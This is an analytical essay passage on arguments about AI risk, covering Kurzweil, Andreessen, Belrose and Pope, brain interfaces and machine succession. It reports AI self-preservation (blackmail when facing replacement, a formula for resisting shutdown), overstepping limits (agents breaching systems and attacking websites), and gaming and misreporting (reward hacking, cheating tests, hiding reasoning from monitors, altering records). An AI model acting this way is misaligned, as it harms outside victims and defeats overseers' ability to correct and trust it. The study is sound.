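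Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values because it would be us. Hibbard asked which of us he meant. He expected the wealthy and powerful to get the technology first, and everyone else to get it later "if they allow it". Without regulation, AI would extend existing military and economic competition. Differences in intelligence between people could become greater than the present difference between people and their pets, while people kept all their competitive instincts. Hibbard thought the stronger would then respect the weaker about as much as people respect animals now, despite Kurzweil's principle of "respect for human consciousness". He wanted the public to hear about this and choose before it happened.

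Hibbard then applied Kurzweil's reasoning to nuclear weapons, which people also build and control, and which would therefore reflect our values and need no regulation. Kurzweil preferred an open market to secretive government programmes for AI, but Hibbard was sure he would not have wanted an open market in nuclear weapons. That month, Kurzweil and Bill Joy had argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard saw no reason for Kurzweil to reject controls on AI if he accepted them on a virus and thought AI more dangerous than viruses.

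Nuclear weapons are an inexact comparison because they have no ordinary customers whose complaints could improve them. Passenger aircraft are closer to AI in this respect. Airlines lose business when planes crash, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to build safe ones, but governments still certify every design. The aircraft example therefore still supports Hibbard's conclusion that a market can improve safety but isn't enough on its own.

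Hibbard's last objection was to Kurzweil's admission that no purely technical strategy can work against hostile AI. Kurzweil was thinking of safeguards as a prison, which a clever enough prisoner eventually escapes. Hibbard answered that a technical strategy can work if it designs the greater intelligence not to want to get around people's safeguards, because being clever would then not make it more dangerous.

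Hibbard knew that some people would build machines with other values. He proposed putting resources into AIs that comply with regulation and can help detect and eliminate those that don't. He pointed out that Kurzweil recommended the same approach for engineered viruses and nanobots, since people have to build defences against them even though this is very hard. But the proposal works only if someone can give a machine the right aims and check that it has them.

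Kurzweil has since moved towards Hibbard on some of this. In 2024 he wrote that people should concentrate on making AI safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing. He praised technical research on getting AI systems to reveal all the relevant information they have, and he called government action encouraging. His answer to whose values AI should reflect is still the hope that many people will share the technology.

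### Machines without drives

Andreessen argues that AI lacks the drive to survive and compete because, unlike animals, it did not evolve. He describes it as mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and says it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". He calls the opposite view unscientific, and asks what its testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) still presents AI as best understood as code.

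The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more carefully that people who imagine a machine takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, tyrants want to dominate because natural selection shaped humans that way, and intelligence itself does not produce that desire.

Pinker is probably right that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power, but critics such as Omohundro and Bostrom never assumed that it did. They assume only a system that chooses actions by predicting their results. Such a system, like a chess program, has one part that predicts what each action will lead to and another that scores the outcomes. If a programmer reverses the scoring so that losing counts as winning, the program will try to lose, and just as skilfully. Changing the scoring doesn't make the predictions any worse, which supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

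The same calculation gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose it puts a value *V* on achieving its aim, and will succeed with probability *p* if it keeps running and *q* if people switch it off. Suppose also that training has made it reluctant to resist people, and that this reluctance is worth *c* on the same scale. Resisting shutdown then scores better whenever (*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*, whether the aim is making paperclips or curing malaria. With *V* = 100, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the system resists unless *c* is at least 80.

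More money, computing power or access raises *p* for most aims, so the system has a reason to pursue these as intermediate goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds self-improvement to the list.

The formula also shows where optimists can object. If someone else will finish the job just as well, *p* equals *q* and the system gains nothing by resisting shutdown. A program that only translates sentences makes no such calculation. And if training can make *c* large enough, even a very capable system will let people switch it off. So the disagreement should be about how well training works, not whether the machine is alive.

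Andreessen's other point, that people own and control AI, is also inconclusive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied in 2023 that the builders of the Chernobyl nuclear power station did not want it to melt down, and that AI could become more powerful than any human. Alan Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, complained that Andreessen changes his description of AI to suit the argument. Andreessen describes AI tutors as infinitely patient and compassionate when he discusses the benefits, but describes AI as only code when he discusses the dangers.

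Researchers have since run tests of the kind Andreessen asked for. In 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where emails suggested it was about to be replaced. In one run the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested, and models from other companies behaved similarly. The misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. This is roughly what one would expect from the shutdown argument, and the models behaved this way without being alive.

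However, the model may have been repeating a familiar story rather than working out that shutdown would frustrate its aims. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If so, the tests are weaker evidence for Omohundro's argument. This explanation also creates a problem for Kurzweil, because a system that grows out of human culture can pick up the behaviour of its villains as well as its values.

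### Easier to shape than people

"AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, makes the optimists' most technical case. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Pope, a computer scientist, thinks experience supports his view. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he says that many arguments people made before there was any real AI "turned out to be totally wrong".

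Belrose and Pope begin by comparing AI training with raising children. Parents can't see into a child's brain and have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up to be reasonably decent adults. In their view, AI developers have much better tools. Developers can read and change every one of the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a neural network behaves, and they choose everything it learns from. They can also run an experiment, restore the system to its earlier state and run the experiment again, which no psychologist can do with a person.

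Developers' main tool is gradient descent. They define a loss *L*, a number that is high when the system does badly, and calculate how it would change if they changed each weight *w* slightly. They then replace *w* with *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size, and repeat this many times. Belrose and Pope argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would tend to remove the plan, because the parts of the network that did the plotting could help lower the loss instead.

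Belrose and Pope also think that human values are fairly simple. Children learn them within a few years, so values can't be as complicated as science or engineering. Language models can already judge complicated actions in moral terms. Each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next, and Belrose and Pope think this could continue up to very high levels of capability.

Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, accepts much of this for systems weaker than people. He expects a clever AI to understand human values easily, but says that understanding them doesn't make it care about them. He also rejects the claim about secret plans, arguing that an AI with an aim unrelated to humanity will get a high score in training if it knows it needs one. Gradient descent, he says, will then improve its ability to score without changing its aim.

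If two versions of a system behave identically in training, one honest and one with a hidden aim, they have the same loss, and gradient descent does not favor either. Belrose and Pope argue that hiding an aim takes up space and effort, so the honest version would perform slightly better and training would favor it. Samin thinks a capable system could perform well with a wide range of aims. They disagree about how much a hidden aim reduces performance, and neither side measured it.

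An experiment at OpenAI has since provided some evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model largely stopped revealing such plans but still often cheated. Gradient descent had worked as designed, reducing the written plans that the penalty measured, but this made it harder for the researchers to see what the model was doing.

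Training can also spread a fault from one kind of behaviour to others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic experiment published in November 2025, in which a model was trained on real programming tasks used in developing Claude. The model learned reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task properly. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of this.

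The two results show that precise control over a model's weights isn't the same as precise control over its aims. Nate Soares of MIRI had made a similar point in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, writing that there is "a huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside. He thought people could probably work it out eventually, but that research was too slow. Neither result shows that AI is impossible to control, however. In both cases researchers found the problem using the access that Belrose and Pope describe, and the OpenAI team advised developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

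In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares explaining a language model's behaviour with explaining an aeroplane's. If an aeroplane keeps pitching to the left, its designers can usually find out why fairly quickly, but it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" where someone expected "banana".

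Byrnes also doubts the comparison with children. He thinks children turn out well mainly because evolution gave them drives such as compassion and the wish to fit in, so parents start with a child who is already close to sharing their values. Nobody knows how to write those drives down. Developers who reward a model for answers people like are teaching it the preferences of adults, which he says is different from giving it the drives that produced those preferences.

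His larger objection is that future AI may not work like today's language models. The human brain changes permanently as it thinks. If an AI did the same, an experiment on it would be out of date as soon as the AI learned something new. Belrose replies that the optimists' argument doesn't depend on language models and should hold wherever developers can directly adjust a system's internals. That is a reasonable answer about training, but it doesn't fully address a system that keeps changing after it has been tested.

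Byrnes would be pessimistic even if control had an easy technical solution, because somebody might not use it. People want to win wars, get rich and impress investors, and some of them will decide that the best way is to build an AI that wants the same thing very strongly. Others will build one out of curiosity, or because they think it wrong to make a mind that exists only to serve. If such an AI is capable enough and its desires outweigh its habit of obeying, Byrnes expects it to escape human control for good. Human survival would then depend on how well everyone else could defend themselves.

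This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt the 1% figure, since it applies even if Belrose and Pope are right on every technical point.

### Chances to intervene

Even if some systems turn out badly, people might catch the fault in time. Pinker's version of this argument is that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people shouldn't build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he worried mainly about misuse.

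Swoboda and colleagues present the argument as a series of checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. On this view, people could intervene at each checkpoint and so prevent the disaster. Blake Richards and his co-authors, whose 2023 essay contains the fullest version of the argument, add that an AI would depend on people for energy and chips, and would want to preserve humanity much as people want to preserve the plants that make oxygen.

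Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, influence public opinion and break into computer systems. It could also prepare for a shutdown by copying itself, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

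They find the first checkpoint more promising, because people are still in control before they build a superintelligence. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to build it. Recognising the danger is hard because new abilities often appear in AI models without warning, and researchers' explanations of what happens inside a model can be plausible but wrong. Agreement is hard too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a letter asking for a six-month pause, and no leading laboratory joined.

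This analysis leaves out the systems between today's AI and superintelligence. The first AI capable of serious damage may be much weaker than a superintelligence, and people could learn a lot from its failures while they were still able to stop it. Optimists who expect gradual progress rely on this, but their argument holds only if somebody notices the warning, tells others and acts on it before the next generation of models arrives.

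### The incidents of 2026

Several AI companies faced this situation in 2026. In May, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, its agents began the activities that led to a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's August report on OpenAI's investigation concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers in charge.

According to the Shepparton News, the investigation found that agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems to cheat on tests or to gain more freedom of movement. Several agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, and some worked together. Agents also cheated on tests unrelated to security, including one that used a spreadsheet. Some models tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records.

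Other cases took longer to become public. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had been active since mid-May on DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, where they reportedly made over 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks without disclosing it. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached twelve more websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents.

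OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The total had reached 19 by mid-October, with most cases dating from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

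Anthropic had incidents of its own. It searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

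The misunderstanding explains only part of this. When Anthropic changed a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

According to The Next Web, all four cases occurred in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, and the models lacked the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products. An internal research model also attacked other organisations' systems.

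These events count against the market argument because many of them happened in tests, before any customer could accept or reject the behaviour, and the victims were outsiders such as Hugging Face and the company whose website Claude attacked. They also make Andreessen's position harder to defend in practice. OpenAI had to deal with agents that broke into its systems to get more freedom of movement, whether or not the agents really "wanted" it.

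### What optimists can claim from the record

Optimists can fairly point out that none of these incidents was a catastrophe. Anthropic described Claude's actions in its security incidents as misaligned but narrow in scope. Claude never abandoned its assigned exercise for another goal, and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. In some cases it tried to stop the task. An AI trying to take power would presumably have behaved differently.

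Misbehaviour also seems rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that, in Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. At that rate, a system that produced a billion responses could still get around restrictions up to 100,000 times. A low average is good news for an ordinary user, but one serious failure could matter more than all the harmless failures combined.

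Developers have also reduced some faults, as Belrose and Pope would expect. Anthropic reports substantial progress on the blackmail tests, and Gulf News says the company considers the behaviour fully removed from newer models. But recent models are better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Anthropic's researchers have also described newer cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change or coached a person to act for them.

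METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. METR collected these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive people in general. They do show that some agents already hide what they do, which makes it less safe to assume that people will notice faults early.

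The companies also deserve some credit for openness. Anthropic released a transcript for others to study and says it notified everyone affected by its incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

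However, the disclosures came late, sometimes only after outsiders had found the problem. Five months passed between the first incidents in May and the disclosures in mid-October. METR has found that the length of task AI can complete doubles every three and a half months among newer models. At that rate, it would grow about 2.7-fold in five months.

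## Merging with machines, or being succeeded by them

Kurzweil also answers the problem of controlling superintelligent AI by predicting that people will become part of it. He expects them to add a nonbiological component to their decision-making in the 2030s. He expects that component to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same, so he thinks human thought will be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s. He asks where human decision-making will be "when our own thoughts largely use nonbiological systems". People worry about losing control to AI because they picture humans and AI as separate parties, but he thinks there will be only one party after a merger.

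### The steps to a merger

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes that the merger can begin once an AI can pass as human in conversation, which he expects by 2029. In the 2030s, he predicts, people will connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud that simulate extra layers of neurons. He expects enormous gains because neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion, and because more layers would allow more abstract ideas. He predicts that the nonbiological part of people's minds will by then supply thousands of times more capacity than the biological part, and that by 2045 people will have extended their minds many millions of times over.

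Kurzweil also uses "merging" in a looser sense. In November 2026 Fortune quoted him as saying that AI "did not come from Mars" and that by putting language into machines people are already expanding who they are. This reasonably describes how people use AI, but it does little to solve the problem of control. People and AI agents were already working closely together in 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the company's systems. The problem could disappear only if the machine became part of a person's mind.

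### What brain interfaces can do in 2026

A brain–computer interface records electrical activity from neurons, and software called a decoder translates it into commands. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man from Arizona, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The implant lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go, which is simpler than the AI "fused right into his brain" that Vance describes in *The Merge*.

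Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays*. Its rival Paradromics is testing a system of up to four units with 421 electrodes each, for a maximum of 1,684. If the brain has 100 billion neurons, as Kurzweil assumes, Neuralink has one electrode for about every 100 million of them.

The best evidence that brain–computer interfaces are useful in everyday life comes from a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. When he tried to speak, a decoder turned the activity in his speech motor cortex into text at an average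 of 56 words per minute. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words per minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The man rated 92% of the decoded sentences as at least mostly correct, and he kept a full-time job.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, usually by asking the user to click on highlighted squares in a grid. With *N* squares, *C* correct clicks and *W* wrong ones in *t* seconds, the rate is log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*)/*t*. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click adds nearly 10 bits, so 10 bits per second means about one correct click per second. Neuralink (2024) reported that Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and later 8.0. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a later participant passed 10 within a week, and that able-bodied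 people using a mouse score 8 to 10. The man in the ALS study reached 2.9, with electrodes in a region that mainly controls speech.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate, over 200 bits per second, but the company measured it in sheep. Its researchers played sequences of tones to the animals and worked out which tones they had heard from activity in the auditory cortex. The result shows how much the device can read from a brain, but not how quickly a person could communicate with it.

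Sending information into the brain is harder. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes a study of five people who received electrical stimulation through implants for two to ten years. The stimulation produced sensations of touch, which are useful for someone with a robotic hand but very far from extra layers of abstract thought.

Few people have these implants. Xing and colleagues cite a count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, or 214 on a broader definition. Neuralink has since implanted its device in more than 30 people. In November 2026 the company said that American regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

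The number of electrodes has also grown slowly by Kurzweil's standards. The first long-term implant of this kind had 96 in 2004, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 review for clinicians. Going from 96 to 1,024 in twenty years means doubling about every six years, whereas Kurzweil says computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. Nobody knows how many connections a merged mind would need, but an implant in 2045 would have about 12,000 electrodes at the slower rate and about 56 million, or one for every 1,800 neurons, at the faster rate.

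Kurzweil expects a new method to replace electrodes, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. His book suggests sending billions of nanobots into the brain through the bloodstream, which he calls noninvasive. Sam Kean, reviewing the book in *We Are the Borg* for The American Scholar, concluded that he and Kurzweil have "very different definitions" of the word. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Subsense, the start-up Kurzweil now advises, is working on an interface that uses inhaled nanoparticles and needs no surgery. A new method could break the trend, but Kurzweil's past predictions of dates have been least reliable in medical nanotechnology.

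### Bostrom's case against interfaces

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom judged brain-computer interfaces an unlikely route to superintelligence. If he is right, they are also an unlikely way for people to keep up with AI.

He begins with the medical risks. A paralysed person has a much stronger reason to accept brain surgery than a healthy person does. Xing and colleagues report 68 device-related adverse events in the BrainGate trials, which followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days. That is about one for every six months of use, and half were skin problems around the connector or incision. Six of the 68 were serious, or about one every five and a half years.

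Even implants that work well spread slowly. US regulators first approved deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and tremor, in 1997. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has since helped about 244,000 patients worldwide, and that only 1% to 2% of eligible Americans have the operation each year.

Bostrom's second argument is that people can get most of the benefits of a brain implant from a computer outside their heads. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. People learn slowly because understanding takes time, so a faster connection would mostly deliver information they couldn't absorb. They also couldn't download knowledge directly, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Engineers could get round this by having the computer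 do the understanding too, but such a computer would already be an AGI, and implanting it would add little.

Musk replies that the bottleneck is output. People take in a great deal through their eyes but can express only a few words or clicks per second, and an interface could raise that rate. Decoders have also made the differences between brains less of an obstacle, since the one in the ALS study learned a single man's patterns and kept adjusting as they drifted. But the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that almost all human behaviour, including speech, runs at around 10 bits per second. They think the brain itself sets this limit, in which case a faster interface would have little more to transmit.

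Bostrom's argument is stronger against interfaces that only connect a person to a computer than against Kurzweil's proposal, which would add new cortex and so speed up thought as well as communication. However, nobody has built anything of that kind, even in an animal.

### The years before a merger

Kurzweil's dates create a problem for his argument. He expects human-level AI by 2029 but largely nonbiological thought only in the late 2030s, which leaves perhaps ten years in which AI is at least as capable as people and hardly anyone has merged with it. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, it grows about 180-fold in that time. People would need some other way to keep AI under control during those years, or they might never get the chance to merge. If that other way worked, they would no longer need the merger for safety.

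Kurzweil could answer that AI will shorten the gap by speeding up brain research, and he expects self-improving AI to help unite people with machines in the 2030s. But people would already need to trust that AI, because it would be designing the device that goes into their heads.

### Who would steer a merged mind

If the technology arrives in time and the machine part of a mind has a thousand times the capacity of the biological part, the low end of what Kurzweil expects in the 2030s, the biological part would account for about 0.1% of the total. By 2045 its share would be less than one part in a million. The machine part would also be millions of times faster, so it could finish a long chain of reasoning before the biological part noticed there was anything to decide.

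Greater capacity wouldn't necessarily put the digital part in control, though. Musk has compared it to a third layer of the brain. The older regions that produce hunger, fear and affection are much less intelligent than the cortex, yet the cortex spends most of its effort satisfying those drives. Perhaps a vast digital layer could serve the cortex in the same way.

This comparison is flawed because the old and new parts of the brain evolved together, in bodies that survived only if the parts cooperated. A company would train the digital layer separately, using methods that have already produced agents with unwanted aims. Someone would still have to make that layer serve the rest of the mind, which is the alignment problem. Once merged with a person, the AI would also be much harder to switch off.

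*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) gives an enthusiast's picture of how such a partnership might feel. Bashkansky joined Conduit, a start-up trying to turn thoughts into text without surgery, and expects AI to become "a natural, joyful extension of you". In an imagined morning in 2027, a headband picks up vague thoughts, and Conduit's model uses its knowledge of what the wearer might say to write instructions for AI agents. While making coffee, the wearer thinks briefly about lunch with a job candidate, and the AI starts updating a chart that could be useful for the conversation. This is harmless and even helpful, but the wearer never decided to update the chart. Afterwards, it would be hard to tell the person's decisions from the model's guesses.

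Kean doubts that a brain and a machine could work together at all. His example, taken from Kurzweil's book, is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One clue asked for an elected body with 736 members. Watson correctly answered the European Parliament, but its third choice was "universal suffrage", which isn't a body of any kind. Kurzweil himself calls this kind of processing alien to human thought. Kean asks whether connecting it to a brain would produce anything but a jumble. Today's language models converse much more like people than Watson did, but fluent answers don't show that the processing behind them is similar to human thought.

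### Who would merge first

Hibbard warned in 2005 that the rich and powerful would get enhancement first. Kurzweil usually replies that new technology is expensive only while it works badly, and that by the time it works well almost everyone can afford it. Mobile phones followed this pattern, and the first people to receive brain implants have been paralysed patients rather than the very rich.

But a short delay matters more when the product is intelligence than when it is a phone. If the expansion grew from a thousandfold in 2035 to a millionfold in 2045, capacity would double about once a year. Someone who joined three years late would then have an eighth of the capacity of the first customers, who could use their lead to write the rules or buy up the supply.

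The companies running the computers would have power over everyone who merged. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht with ALS who used an implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years it was her only way to start communicating. Her control of the implant eventually became unreliable and she had to stop using it, although nobody found a technical fault. A person who did most of their thinking on a company's servers would be even more dependent, and the company could raise its prices, change the software or go bankrupt.

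### Whether the same person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that merging with machines might kill the people who undergo it. She worries partly because nobody knows whether microchips could support consciousness, but she sees a danger even if they can. "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you," she writes in a passage quoted by Fortune. Someone who chose enhancement could end their own life without knowing it, and the new person would remember the old one's childhood and report that everything had gone well.

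Kurzweil argues that a person is a pattern of information, and that the person survives the constant replacement of the body's atoms because the pattern continues. The roboticist Hans Moravec defended this idea in *Mind Children* (1988) with a thought experiment in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, one thin layer at a time. The patient can compare each new layer with the old one before agreeing to continue. Moravec argues that if no single step kills the patient, the whole series doesn't either.

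Schneider replies that a pattern can be copied. If a machine scanned someone's brain and built two exact copies, both would have the same claim to be the original, but they would be two different people. So having the right pattern can't be enough to make someone the same person. Requiring the change to be gradual avoids the copies, but then continuity matters as well as the pattern, and nobody has shown how much of the brain can change before continuity is lost. Kurzweil's plan also goes well beyond Moravec's surgery, because enhancement deliberately changes the pattern that the surgeon tries to preserve.

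The best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that survival is a matter of degree and that strict identity isn't what people should care about. A fifty-year-old shares few memories or opinions with the five-year-old they used to be, yet most people don't regard growing up as death. On this view, the enhanced person could inherit enough from the original person to make the change worthwhile. But the more a merged mind differs from the person who agreed to merge, the weaker the claim that humans have kept control, and at some point the merger becomes gradual replacement.

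### Machines as heirs

Moravec was content for machines to replace humans. He expected intelligent machines to outgrow people within a century and described them as humanity's children, who would carry on its culture as biological children carry on its genes. In *Robot* (1999) he imagined a comfortable retirement for humans, supported by taxes on fully automated companies, while the most capable machines moved into space. He also wrote that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors.

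Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, made a similar case in a 2023 talk on AI succession. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He concludes that succession is inevitable, and suggests that people can choose to see the machines as offspring and take pride in them. He doesn't claim that every succession would go well, and he compares people's responsibility to that of parents who teach children good values without planning their whole lives.

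Some founders of e/acc, the movement for faster technological progress, go further. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and co-founder, argued in 2022 that the universe favours forms of matter that capture and use more energy, and that the movement owes no special loyalty to biological life. Other supporters, including Andreessen, want faster progress because they think it will benefit people.

These positions share the premise that something machines can have, such as intelligence, consciousness, culture or growth, is important in itself, and that being human or biological isn't. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "speciesist" for putting human survival ahead of digital minds.

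If "humanity" includes its machine descendants, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe, provided that the machines flourish. A permanent ban on superintelligence could be one, because it would prevent most of the minds that might have existed. Someone who values conscious experience or human culture would still call Bostrom's paperclip machine a disaster, because making paperclips requires neither, but someone who values only intelligence or the use of energy would find it harder to explain what had gone wrong.

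### Objections to succession

Even if Sutton's four steps are all correct, they show only that succession will happen, not that people should welcome it, since something inevitable can still be bad. The steps are also open to doubt. Humans have no world government, but they have agreed on some limits, including a ban on biological weapons, and Sutton doesn't show that they couldn't delay superintelligence until they understood it better.

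A more serious problem is that the machines that succeed us might not be conscious. Bostrom warned of a future full of astonishing technology with no conscious being to enjoy it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Experts disagree about whether AI can be conscious. In Fortune's collection, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, says that AIs do not feel or suffer. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for consciousness in AI is growing quickly and that researchers will soon take the possibility seriously. As long as they disagree, replacing people with machines would mean replacing minds that are certainly conscious with ones that may not be.

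Even conscious machines might not carry on anything people care about. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, superior intelligence doesn't make a successor worthy. Moravec and Sutton therefore need a solution to alignment nearly as much as people who want humans to stay in charge. Their machines wouldn't have to obey anyone, but somebody would still have to pass good values on to them.

Finally, people alive now have interests of their own. Parents can be glad that their children will outlive them without agreeing to be killed by them, and machines could flourish in a world that still has people. Moravec accounts for these interests in his retirement plan, but the plan depends on the machines continuing to pay for it long after anyone could make them. Consent is also a concern, because succession would affect billions of people but might be decided by a few companies, or happen without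 anyone deliberately choosing it. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that as AI becomes part of daily life, many people are getting used to the push to digitise everything, including humanity.

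## Whether defences can keep up with misuse

Even if AI systems do exactly what their users want, some users will want to steal, sabotage or kill. Kurzweil expects defences to grow along with these threats, and his main evidence is the history of computer viruses.

### The argument from computer viruses

In his 2000 reply to Joy, Kurzweil called programmers' defences against computer viruses an "immune system". He said it had kept the damage to a tiny fraction of the benefit of computers, and he expected deadlier threats to meet a far stronger response. He added that more people are willing to release a virus when it is unlikely to kill anyone, so the defences had succeeded against an unusually large number of attackers.

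Kurzweil (2006), in *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, a lecture from the previous year, argues that defences against computer viruses work because programmers need no licence and no regulator has to approve their products. They can therefore answer a new virus within hours or days, and they keep up even though virus writers have the same tools. He puts the benefits at hundreds of times the damage, down from the thousand times or more he claimed in 2000. He doesn't show a calculation for either figure, but his conclusion doesn't depend on a precise one, since nobody has proposed giving up the internet because of viruses.

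His claim about deadlier threats is weaker. People may well try harder to stop a lethal virus, but that helps only if they can do something effective in time. Kurzweil saw this problem in biology, where drug companies have to satisfy regulators but a bioterrorist "does not have to put his or her invention through the FDA", the American drug regulator. He called for a defence programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Scientists would read a new virus's genome within days, then design and quickly mass-produce a drug to switch off its genes. He said the technology to do this already existed but nobody was organising the work.

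The Covid-19 pandemic partly tested this idea, with vaccines in place of gene-silencing drugs. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. But American and British regulators did not authorise any vaccine until December, after large trials, and by the end of the year countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths. Design was as fast as Kurzweil had hoped, but testing and manufacturing were not. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows more than thirty-thousandfold in two months, so even a much quicker vaccine could come too late for many people.

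### The broadcast architecture

Besides the immune system, Kurzweil wanted regulators to oversee dangerous work, scientists to follow ethical guidelines, and police to use computers for surveillance, though he knew this would conflict with privacy.

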